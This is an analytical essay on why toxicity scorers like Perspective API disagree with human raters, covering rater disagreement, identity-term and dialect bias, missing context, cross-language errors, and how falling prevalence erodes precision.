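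The figure of 0.734 is less of a ceiling than Gordon and colleagues suggest. Their oracle outputs only yes or no, so ties lower its AUC, as they did for single workers in the Wikipedia study. A scorer that ranked comments by the share of people who object would do better, so the figure limits yes-or-no decisions rather than rankings. The figure also depends on the noise correction. The oracle's AUC is 0.697 without correction and 0.806 with a second method, which predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters.

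The correction also leaves some noise in place. For 577 comments, some raters had given at least three answers, enough to estimate their primary labels directly. On these comments, the correction moved the measured AUC only 35.5% of the way to the value calculated from those labels. Real disagreement is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the main result implies, though hardly small enough to restore an AUC of 0.97. The method finds little disagreement on some other tasks. When raters had to decide which meaning a word had in a sentence, the oracle matched 99.7% of individual answers.

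### Who disagrees with whom

Several studies have found that settled disagreement follows patterns in the population, so it matters whom a researcher recruits. The largest, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 crowd workers in the United States, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, and for 85% of comments they did not all choose the same point.

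That figure overstates how much the raters disagreed, because it counts a comment as disputed even when four raters answered "not at all toxic" and one answered "slightly toxic". The researchers also deliberately included many comments from the range of Perspective scores where raters in a pilot study had agreed least.

The differences between groups are more informative. The table shows the odds that a participant would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, relative to a comparison group and with other traits held constant.

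| Participant | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 |

If the comparison group called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.84 would mean that the other group called about 32% toxic. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did liberals and conservatives. Religious and LGBTQ+ participants were both more likely than others to call a comment toxic, but they may have objected to different comments. Replacing one group with the other in a rater pool could therefore change the verdicts on particular comments without changing the average.

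Perspective's scores correlated with the participants' ratings at only 0.39. A sample with many contested comments tends to lower the correlation, and ordinary comments, most of them plainly harmless, would be easier to score.

The survey's best-known result is that giving each person a separate threshold raised accuracy by 86%, from 0.37 to 0.68. This is accuracy at predicting which comments a participant would rather not see, not which comments are toxic. The shared threshold was also a very weak baseline. The researchers chose it to maximise F1, which several values between 0.18 and 0.49 did equally well. At 0.18 it would hide about nine comments in ten, and its precision of 0.35 means that participants were happy to see most of what it hid. A rule that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. Some of the personal thresholds'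 accuracy may also come from fitting them to a handful of ratings per person, as the study mentions no separate comments for testing them.

Thresholds for whole demographic groups helped much less. The best division, by age, raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.44. A person's demographic group is evidently a weak predictor of which comments that person would want hidden.

Personalisation can also go wrong when it relies on the scorer to estimate what offends each user. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model's replies to individual users. They estimated each user's sensitivity from the Perspective scores of chatbot replies the user had disliked, then used Perspective again to measure success. All seven of their methods brought the model's toxicity profile closer to that of replies the users preferred, by 28% to 47%. The method with the largest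 gain was among the least personal, since it mostly made replies milder for everybody. Diaconescu and colleagues call their profiles a proxy for perceived harm. If Perspective's scores don't reflect what offends a user, the profile and the test will contain the same error.

Raters' beliefs predict some of their labels better than their demographic groups do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard set measuring resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

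The higher people scored on that scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they tended to find the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative raters also tended to find them less racist (−0.44). Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59. Ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly by race, although the researchers had expected white raters to be harsher. More conservative raters and those with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, with correlations below 0.1. Raters with more traditional values tended to find the swearing more offensive (0.25). A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found similar patterns for the anti-Black and dialect posts.

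Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). They concluded that Perspective seems to underestimate anti-Black toxicity as people with more racist beliefs do.

This evidence is weak because the difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot. A correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too low. People with few racist beliefs may have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts very racist, which would leave little variation for any scorer to match. The evidence for African American English is firmer. Perspective's scores followed the ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English more closely than those of people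 who don't (*p* = 0.003).

Goyal and colleagues at Jigsaw tested whether raters' identities affect their ratings. They recruited three groups of young American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one that was neither. All rated the same comments, many of which mentioned these identities. Every rater had first scored at least 75% on a screening test. The researchers left ambiguous comments about the two communities out of the test to avoid teaching raters a "right" answer. Differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the rating form.

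Rater identity had a statistically significant effect on the labels for identity-related comments. Goyal and colleagues argue for recruiting raters from the communities that comments discuss, since outsiders may miss a coded insult or mistake friendly in-group language for abuse. They also note that expertise doesn't guarantee fairness, citing a classifier trained on experts' labels that labelled tweets associated with Black users sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets associated with white users.

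### The case for a single label

Averaging several raters' answers is still useful because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes. This is one reason ten workers predicted other workers' verdicts much better than one did in the Wikipedia study. Gordon and colleagues estimate that about 12% of labels in the Jigsaw data differ from the rater's settled opinion. Treating every such label as a minority viewpoint would mean modelling mistakes as if they were opinions.

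Unless a platform offers personal filters, it also needs one rule for everyone, because it can't remove a comment for 60% of its readers and leave it up for the rest. If every reader counts equally and wrongly removing a comment is as bad as wrongly keeping it, following the majority disappoints the fewest people. In Stanford HAI's article *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon accepts that any decision will make someone unhappy and suggests that platforms should think about who that is.

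The argument for majorities leaves open who should vote. If a slur targets 3% of the population, a random panel of five will usually include none of the people it is aimed at. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed that a platform choose the make-up of a "jury" and use a model to predict its verdict. Stanford HAI reports that content moderators who tried this chose juries more diverse than the full set of raters, and that 14% of toxicity decisions changed. The platform would still apply a single rule to everyone.

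Clearer instructions can reduce some of the disagreement, because part of it comes from loose wording and a moderator can apply a written policy without agreeing with it. Gordon warns, however, that stricter definitions can lead raters to hide their real views in order to give the "right" answer. That isn't a problem for a platform that wants its policy applied, but it is a serious one for a researcher who wants to know what readers find toxic. Gordon and colleagues also cite a study of a large Reddit forum in which even experienced moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

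The best reply to the pessimistic reading of the 0.73 figure is that a score can estimate the share of readers who find a comment toxic. If six in ten readers find a comment toxic, 0.6 is the right score, and Perspective's training pushes its scores towards such shares. Gordon and colleagues answer that a platform will eventually turn the score into a decision, and 40% of readers will object to that decision however accurate the score was. This is true of moderation, but not of a social scientist who averages scores over a million comments without having to decide whether each one is toxic.

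The result can change greatly depending on whether researchers measure the average share of readers offended or the number of comments that offend a majority. If each of 1,000 comments would offend 30% of readers, accurate scores would average 0.3, but no comment would offend a majority. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so a study that compares one with the other will find an error where there is none.

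### Language models as judges of group opinion

If the target is the share of a group that objects, a scorer only has to estimate a percentage, not imitate any one person. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large language models do this compared with people. It used 120 online comments, each labelled by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. The share of each group that called a comment toxic served as the correct answer. Other people and a range of language models then had to guess that share without seeing the labels.

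The researchers measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true share. A single GPT estimate had a lower error than a single person's guess for all three groups, even when people guessed about their own group. Women, for example, were worse than the model at predicting what women would say. People's guesses varied widely and tended to be too low. Guesses about another group could be even worse, especially when women estimated men's judgements.

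A model's estimate of women's opinion was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. One woman's label is an honest report of her opinion but a poor estimate of the group's, because it can only be 0 or 1. Its expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*), or 0.24 for a comment that 60% of the group would call toxic. Averaging *n* labels divides this by *n*:

expected squared error = *q*(1 − *q*) / *n*

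With three labels the typical error on such a comment is 28 percentage points, and with five it is 22, though errors are smaller on comments that nearly everybody agrees on. A model that matches a handful of raters is therefore useful but not very precise. A larger panel will eventually be more accurate than the model, because the error of direct labels keeps falling as more people answer, while a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time it is run.

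Agreement between a model's repeated answers is not evidence that the model is close to human opinion, because the answers can share a bias. Amin and colleagues compared language models before and after training to follow instructions. For one version of Google's Gemma, that training cut the variance of its estimates about 33-fold, but its average error in one direction grew from about 1 percentage point to 10.

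The advantage over people also has limits. In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot replies, all 16 models tested became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to Black and Latina women with college degrees. Narrowing the group doesn't always reduce accuracy, as several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general. But errors were generally larger for less common groups.

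Models also predicted some differences between groups poorly. Amin and colleagues tested whether estimates captured which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. The correlation with the real differences was 0.31 for people guessing about their own group, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the models. A model can estimate both groups' overall levels well and still miss how they differ. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people.

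Asking a model to reason at length sometimes made matters worse. One comment declared that men are trash, and 89% of non-binary raters called it toxic. A version of Alibaba's Qwen estimated 42%, having reasoned that the comment was not aimed at non-binary people. It had applied its own test of toxicity instead of predicting how the group would react. (With only about 15 raters per comment, the non-binary shares are themselves uncertain by as much as 13 percentage points, so small errors for that group mean little.)

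### Targets that a scorer can approach

A scorer can learn to predict exactly what share of a specified population would call a text toxic under a specified definition. Disagreement among raters does not prevent this, because the share reflects that disagreement. The population matters, because a score that is exactly right for American crowd workers may be wrong for a newspaper's readers.

The majority label of a large panel also works as a target, except where opinion is almost evenly divided, but it is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters agree. Many benchmarks use the majority of only three or five raters, which is too unstable for any model to match perfectly.

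No scorer can always match the opinion of a randomly chosen person unless everybody agrees. It could do better with a particular person if it has their earlier ratings, but that person's inconsistency would still limit it. If people's labels differ from their settled opinions 12% of the time, a scorer that predicted every settled opinion correctly would match about 88% of the labels.

Testing a scorer against the share of people who find a text toxic does not always require a large panel for every text. If 1,000 texts have a score of 0.6 and one randomly chosen person labels each of them, about 600 of the labels should be "toxic", give or take 30. Individual labels are noisy, but most of the noise cancels out across the texts. This tests only calibration, and a scorer that gave every text the average score would pass. Researchers need several raters per text, for at least part of the sample,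 to find out whether the scorer also separates a text that offends 30% of people from one that offends 90%.

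## Profanity, identity terms, missing context and unfamiliar text

Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater who saw the comment in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* called it not at all toxic. The error comes from how a scorer learns, not from disagreement among raters.

A scorer is trained on comments and their labels, without information about the writers' intentions, so it learns which words usually come with a toxic label. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Moderation* that 85% of the sentences containing one of their neutral terms for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech" in HateXplain, a public collection of posts labelled for hate speech. A model that had only such a term to go on would minimise its training penalty by giving a score of 0.85. A real model also uses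 the rest of the sentence, but the term still raises the score. This improves the scores on HateXplain, but on a support forum where 2% of the comments with that term are hateful, it would mostly cause false alarms.

A cue like this is a learned shortcut that predicts the training labels but doesn't itself make a text toxic. Harmless comments that contain the cue therefore score too high, and hostile comments without it score too low.

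### Friendly swearing

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examines 200 comments with very large gaps between Perspective's score and the study participants' average rating. Perspective scored 100 of them too high and 100 too low. Of the 100 it overrated, 82% contained profanity that participants did not find toxic. Another 6% were merely negative, such as "Song sucks", and 4% used a negative word for emphasis, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing".

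The 82% figure describes Perspective's worst overestimates. It doesn't mean that Perspective misjudges 82% of comments with swear words, or that swearing causes 82% of its errors. Profanity is often evidence of toxicity, and participants in the same survey gave it as a reason for calling a comment toxic more often than anything except insults. A scorer that ignored swear words would probably agree with people less often overall.

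A single word can affect a toxicity score too much. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, cite an earlier experiment in which "You are great" scored 0.03 and the same sentence with the F-word before "great" scored 0.82. Few readers would think the word turns the compliment into abuse. The effect also depended on the scorer recognising the word. In the survey study, "nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, but 0.93 when the researchers put spaces between its parts. Both results predate the current model, which handles unusual spellings better.

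### Identity terms and what Jigsaw did about them

The same kind of shortcut caused Perspective's false alarms over identity terms, which Google traced to unbalanced comments in its training data. Early versions scored even "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Jigsaw's researchers built a test for this by filling a gap in template sentences with different identity terms, which produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference in score must come from the term. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues, in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call rare among commercial providers.

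To discourage a model from treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a developer can add harmless comments that contain it to the training data until the word no longer predicts the label. Adding more comments with the same proportion of attacks to harmless uses would reinforce the association.

There is some evidence that Perspective got better at handling identity terms. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in 2024: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the researchers read a sample of texts that the services had wrongly flagged. They used SHAP, a method that hides parts of a text and measures how the score changes, to find which words had driven each score. Neutral statements flagged because of an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for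 the other four services.

That fits with Jigsaw's work having succeeded, but a small share of errors doesn't mean a low error rate. A service that wrongly flags many slurs will have a smaller share of every other kind of mistake, and slurs were Perspective's largest category. The two readers who coded the errors also agreed only moderately (kappa 0.61). In a separate test, the team replaced terms for majority groups with terms for minorities in otherwise identical sentences. All five services, including Perspective, still gave higher scores on average when the term referred to LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" had a much larger effect than LGBTQ+ terms in general (0.24 compared with 0.05).

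A fix based on a list of known terms can also miss terms that aren't on the list. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. To find such terms without a list, they searched 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, for local words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then put each word into 33 template sentences. Words such as "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist" raised the scores most in sentences whose original scores were in the middle of the range.

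Higher scores would be justified if local readers found these words offensive, so Ghosh and colleagues asked 25 people in each country to rate them. Indian raters judged the words that raised scores no more offensive than words that hardly affected them. Nigerian raters did find the score-raising words more offensive, though those words included "maggot" and "junkie". Whether a raised score is an error can therefore depend on the country.

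### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

Errors on dialect are harder to fix than errors on identity terms because the labels may be wrong. If raters mistake friendly African American English for hostility, a scorer trained on their labels will learn the same mistake, however many labels they supply. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sap and others that features of the dialect were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of white-aligned English. In their own audit, dialect accounted for 5% of Perspective's false positives and between 1% and 7% of the other services'.

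The finding that Perspective's scores follow the ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English suggests that its raters were a cause of the problem, but doesn't prove it. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw documented so little about its raters that outsiders cannot tell whether the problem came from who the raters were, what instructions they received or which texts they saw.

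Slurs are difficult to score because members of a group may use one among themselves as a sign of belonging, while an outsider uses the same word as an attack. In the audit, non-hateful posts containing slurs made up 23% of Perspective's false positives. Clearly reclaimed slurs, a separate category, accounted for none of Perspective's false positives but 10% of those from OpenAI's service. The two categories are probably hard to tell apart, since a post on its own often gives no clue to who wrote it.

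Counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful remarks, made up another 9%. People who object to a remark often repeat its words. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech detection on Twitter, found neutral tweets of this kind among those scored most hateful. In one, the user asked whether it had been "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'".

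Some apparent errors are errors in the test labels. When the auditors read Perspective's false positives, they judged 13% of them to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 11%.

### Hostility without hostile words

Among the 100 comments that Perspective most underrated in the American survey, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Another 17% were political messages that participants found toxic, and 9% were threats of violence or rape. These are clear cases of incivility, and the identity attacks are what many platforms most want to catch.

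The audit by Hartmann and colleagues measured both kinds of error on four collections, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Its results for Perspective follow.

| Collection | Type of text | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long, explicit | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.972 |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.702 |
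| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.739 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, machine-generated | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.829 |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which comes from Jigsaw's own labelled data. The auditors also kept only comments on which all the raters agreed, so this was close to an ideal test. On HateXplain, whose posts are short and explicit, Perspective wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones. Those posts contain many of the slurs and identity terms that push scores up.

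ToxiGen covers the opposite case, in which text is hateful but contains no slur. One of its sentences claims a "direct correlation" between the melanin in people's skin and their worth, which is plainly racist although it names no group. Perspective missed three quarters of such texts while flagging almost none of the harmless ones. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest", were among those that most lowered its scores for hateful sentences.

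However, the 75% figure overstates how poorly Perspective separated hateful sentences from harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so many of the hateful sentences it missed must have scored above most harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them. Lowering the threshold would have helped much less on HateXplain, where Perspective's ranking was poor.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins wrote a benchmark, SASS (Selected Adversarial SemanticS), to expose such failures. It contains 250 sentences in ten categories. Eight are types of hostility that often come without hostile words, including blackmail, sarcasm, stereotyping and sexual harassment. The ninth contains harmless sentences likely to cause false alarms, and the last is a neutral control. The three researchers rated every sentence from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to make someone leave a discussion, adjusted for differences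 in how each used the scale, and averaged the results.

Perspective gave "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off" a score of 0.23, while the researchers gave it 0.85. Overall, Perspective's F1 was 0.08. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, reached 0.61 when the prompt included a few examples. According to counts calculated from the published percentages, the researchers considered 181 of the 250 sentences toxic, while Perspective flagged only 34, of which nine were toxic. The other 25 were false alarms, including all 18 harmless sentences that contained swear words.

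Neither F1 is a good guide to everyday accuracy. In a typical category of 25 sentences, the researchers selected 15 that Perspective had scored below 0.5, then wrote the other ten using what they had learned. They did not choose any sentences to defeat GPT-3. Most of the benchmark's sentences are also toxic, so a scorer that flagged all 250 would have an F1 of 0.84, well above both. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech benchmark, the two models' F1s were closer, at 0.48 and 0.52.

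SASS's labels also reflect the view of only three researchers, which most readers may not share. The benchmark counts "You shouldn't think that way" as toxic because the sentence could be gaslighting, an attempt to make people doubt their own minds, but many readers would see an ordinary disagreement. Piedras and colleagues suspect that most people would rate SASS sentences as non-toxic, and suggest that showing this would strengthen their argument that majority labels hide harm only a minority notices. If they are right about the ratings, many of Perspective's low scores correctly predict what readers in general think, and SASS measures how far that differs from the three researchers' view. The harassment examples are more convincing evidence of error, because the remark about the dress is hard to read as harmless.

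### The missing conversation

Some errors would remain even if the training labels were perfect. Suppose that friends use a phrase as a joke in 70% of cases and strangers use it as an insult in the other 30%. Of readers who know the situation, 10% would object to the joke and 90% to the insult. A scorer that sees only the phrase has to give both the same score, and the best it can do is the average:

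0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

A score of 0.34 is 0.24 too high for the joke and 0.56 too low for the insult. More examples would only bring the scorer's output closer to 0.34. To be more accurate, the scorer needs information about who is speaking, whom they are addressing, or what came before.

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) tested how much context affects judgements of toxicity. Two separate groups of crowd workers labelled the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with three workers from each group per comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the message it replied to and the title of the discussion. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with the context, and four only without it.

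Five per cent is significant because toxic comments were also rare. The workers without context labelled 11 comments toxic and those with context labelled 16, but only seven comments were on both lists. Nine of the 16 comments considered toxic in context had therefore seemed harmless on their own. For example, "Great argument!" looks like a compliment unless the reader knows that it answers a message calling someone "inherently stupid". These numbers are small and should be treated with caution, and two panels of three workers would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing.

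A larger study found a similar share of changed labels. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed raters 10,000 comments from Civil Comments along with the previous message, and compared their answers with the original ratings, made without it. The toxic or non-toxic label changed for 5.3% of comments. One reply that accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism" seemed toxic to 70% of raters who saw it alone, but to none of those who also saw the message it answered, a complaint about newcomers ruining the country. Another reply, which called someone "such a tattle tale", seemed toxic to 37% of raters without the previous message and 80% with it.

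The two studies found opposite effects of context. Context made the Wikipedia comments seem more toxic on average, and in a further sample of 20,000 it raised the toxic share from 0.6% to 1.5%, though there each group labelled different comments. In Civil Comments, the toxic share of ratings fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%, yet Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier result. Wikipedia may have more veiled sarcasm, and Civil Comments more justified anger. The new study also used five newly recruited workers per comment, while the original ratings came from ten others, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with context.

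Xenos and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with ratings from people who had seen each comment in context. Perspective's average error rose steadily as they narrowed the test to comments whose ratings had changed more with context. Adding the previous message to the text sent to Perspective reduced the error on those comments, but it remained high. The added message made no visible difference on the full set of comments, because so few depended on context.

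Pavlopoulos and colleagues built classifiers that could use the previous message, but because of the same scarcity, none was more accurate than a classifier that ignored it. If only one comment in twenty depends on context, a model has few examples to learn from, and using context well would barely raise its test score. Xenos and colleagues therefore trained a model to find comments likely to be sensitive to context. The 250 it picked included clearly more context-sensitive comments than 250 random ones did. Developers could use such a model to collect training examples in which the previous message changes how toxic a comment seems.

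Both studies gave raters at most one earlier message and a title, so raters still didn't know whether the writer belonged to the group that a slur refers to, or whether two people trading insults were old friends. A scorer could take such facts as input, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends for any successor. The paper also points out that the service would then have to hold more personal data about writers and their targets, many of whom belong to the groups most vulnerable to the risks involved.

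### From comments to tweets, news and other languages

A scorer may do badly on new material because it relies on a shortcut, because its training data included too little text of that kind, or because researchers are using it to measure something other than toxicity.

The clearest case of unfamiliar text comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores for Indian insults with its scores for English wording of the same meaning. An English sentence containing a Hindi insult scored 0.10, and the same sentence with the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. The Hindi word is common in English-language conversation on Indian social media, where people know exactly what it means. Likewise, a sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, scored 0.18, but it scored 0.71 when the researchers replaced the word with "prostitutes in the press".

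Perspective already covered German, but its German scores were strangely high. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their machine translations into English. The median score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

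Machine translation might soften abuse, which would justify the English versions' lower scores. To check, the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into German and English. The German versions again scored higher. German summaries of random Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, though encyclopaedia entries are rarely rude in any language. The researchers collected no human ratings, so they could not measure the error for a given tweet. But the Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, which suggests a problem with German in particular.

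A few exact scores also kept recurring in German and made up more than a tenth of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. In other languages the scores varied smoothly. This looks more like a technical fault than a learned association with particular words. Nogara and colleagues found no words that explained it, but they could not inspect the model. Whatever the cause, comparing raw scores would make German debate look more toxic than debate elsewhere, even if people were equally polite everywhere.

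Political incivility differs from toxicity, but researchers often treat the two as the same. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), a study of American legislators' posts, quotes Perspective's definition of toxicity and calls it "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier can identify incivility. The researchers used Detoxify with a threshold of 0.82, which they chose with the help of hand-labelled posts, and counted 24,242 tweets as uncivil. Tuning the threshold this way can make the total more realistic, but it doesn't help the classifier detect posts in which a lawmaker calmly questions an opponent's right to take part in politics.

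The best F1 of 0.33 on tweets by members of Congress, mentioned earlier, shows how badly the assumption can fail. If precision and the true-positive rate were both 0.33, two thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil and two thirds of the uncivil tweets would be missed. Even a perfect toxicity scorer might do little better at detecting incivility. If a quarter of uncivil tweets were toxic and no civil tweets were, it would flag only that quarter. Its precision would be 1 and its true-positive rate 0.25, giving an F1 of 0.4 for incivility.

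Television news raises a milder form of the same problem. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of civility for a month of three American news programmes. People saw significant differences between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell them apart, and its scores were noisy in the range from civil to borderline civil. Jigsaw trained Perspective to score toxicity rather than civility, and used written comments, in which open insults are much more common than on a news broadcast.

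Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech detection under more realistic conditions than most studies. They randomly sampled tweets posted on 21 September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three trained annotators label each tweet. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score, which is closer to hate speech than the toxicity score. They ranked the tweets from highest to lowest score and measured average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet in the ranking.

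In English, Perspective's average precision was 58.9% on existing academic datasets and 10.1% on the random tweets. Much of that drop would occur even if Perspective distinguished hateful from non-hateful tweets equally well in both, because academic datasets contain far more hate speech, which makes high precision easier to reach. Only 0.4% of the random English tweets were hateful, so ordering them at random would have given an average precision of about 0.4%, and Perspective did about 25 times better. The lower figure is still the relevant one for moderators, because the random tweets reflect how rare hate speech is on Twitter. With the best available models, people would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones.

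Part of the remaining error comes from the difference between toxicity and hate speech. Flagging an ordinary insult is correct for toxicity but a false positive for hate speech. Across the twelve samples, about a third of the 50 tweets with the highest hatefulness scores were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained insults or swearing but did not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

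### What more data or a larger model can fix

Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcut | Replace the cue and keep the meaning | Examples in which cue and hostility occur separately |
| Unfamiliar text | Label new texts under the old definition | Training text from the new source |
| Different concept | Label the same texts under both definitions | Labels for the concept of interest |
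| Missing context | Label the same texts with and without it | Context as an input, with examples where it matters |

All of the remedies involve more than adding data of the same kind. Tonneau and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of labelled examples for a language or country and the best model's accuracy there. Accuracy was higher where the groups covered by existing datasets more closely matched the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76). English datasets, for example, contain little political hate, which is among the most common kinds in English tweets. A correlation across only twelve samples can mislead, and accuracy also looks better where hate speech is more common, as in India. But the result is what one would expect if scorers need training on the right kind of example.

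Larger models help most with unfamiliar text, because they learn from more varied writing before being trained on labels. Jigsaw's 2022 transformer improved most on comments that mix languages, where the Hindi insult had gone undetected. It is less certain that size reduces reliance on shortcuts. GPT-3 had well over a thousand times as many parameters as the smaller version of Perspective's model, and it caught far more of the veiled hostility in SASS. But it still flagged 15 of the 18 harmless sentences with swear words.

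A larger model alone cannot correct a mismatch of concepts, because it would only predict the wrong thing more accurately. In the Nigerian sample, Perspective had an average precision of 8.6%, while a classifier built for Nigerian tweets and trained on local text reached 30.9%. The test's annotators had worked partly from the same definition of hate speech as that classifier's developers.

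## Why agreement falls as language models become less toxic

Even a scorer that never changes becomes less informative as toxic text becomes rarer. This is a problem for the second reading of the assumption, that scores become more trustworthy as developers detoxify their language models. Detoxification leaves the scorer fewer toxic texts to miss, but harmless texts take their place, and the scorer will wrongly flag some of those.

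### Fewer toxic texts, just as many false alarms

How often a flag is right depends on prevalence as well as on how well the scorer tells toxic from harmless text:

precision = (prevalence × true-positive rate) / (prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all texts that the scorer flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not. The table below applies the formula to a scorer with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It covers three hypothetical language models, each less toxic than the one before, with 10,000 texts from each.

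| Prevalence | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | Agreement with raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 82% | 96.2% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 29% | 97.8% | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 4% | 98.0% | 0.07 |

The scorer is equally good in all three rows, so its AUC would be the same. Precision falls sharply because the number of false alarms stays near 200 while toxic texts become rare. Kappa falls almost to zero, but raw agreement rises slightly because this scorer has a lower error rate on harmless texts than on toxic ones. A study that reported only raw agreement could therefore conclude that the scores were getting closer to human judgement.

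Flag counts also fail to show most of the progress. The third model is 100 times less toxic than the first, but it gets about a fifth as many flags (208 compared with 980). A fourth model with a prevalence of 0.2% would be twice as toxic as the third but would get only about 216 flags. With 10,000 texts from each model, a difference of eight flags could easily be due to chance, so the scorer could not reliably rank the two.

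High precision is possible at low prevalence if false positives are rare enough. To keep a precision of 82% when one text in 1,000 is toxic, this scorer would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.02%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall about as fast as the share of the models' texts that are toxic.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports an encouraging result on conversations between software developers, where toxicity is extremely rare. A language model labelled the conversations, and people then reviewed 5,000 of them. Of the 200 that the model had labelled toxic, seven were not, a precision of 96.5%. The paper calls the remaining 3.5% a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless conversations that are flagged. The sample excluded conversations that an earlier validation step had set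 aside for review, so it probably missed many of the hardest cases.

Results are much worse for messages that users write to chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a precision of 11.5% for profanity flags and 1.3% for hate flags. The detector matched text patterns, so its crude rules may have lowered precision as much as the rarity of profanity and hate did.

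Raising the threshold usually makes flags more precise but misses more toxic text. In some of its comparisons, *"You" Is Not Toxic* sets the threshold so that the number of flagged comments equals the number that people labelled toxic. This guarantees the right number of flags, but they may still be on the wrong comments. The method also needs human labels to set that number.

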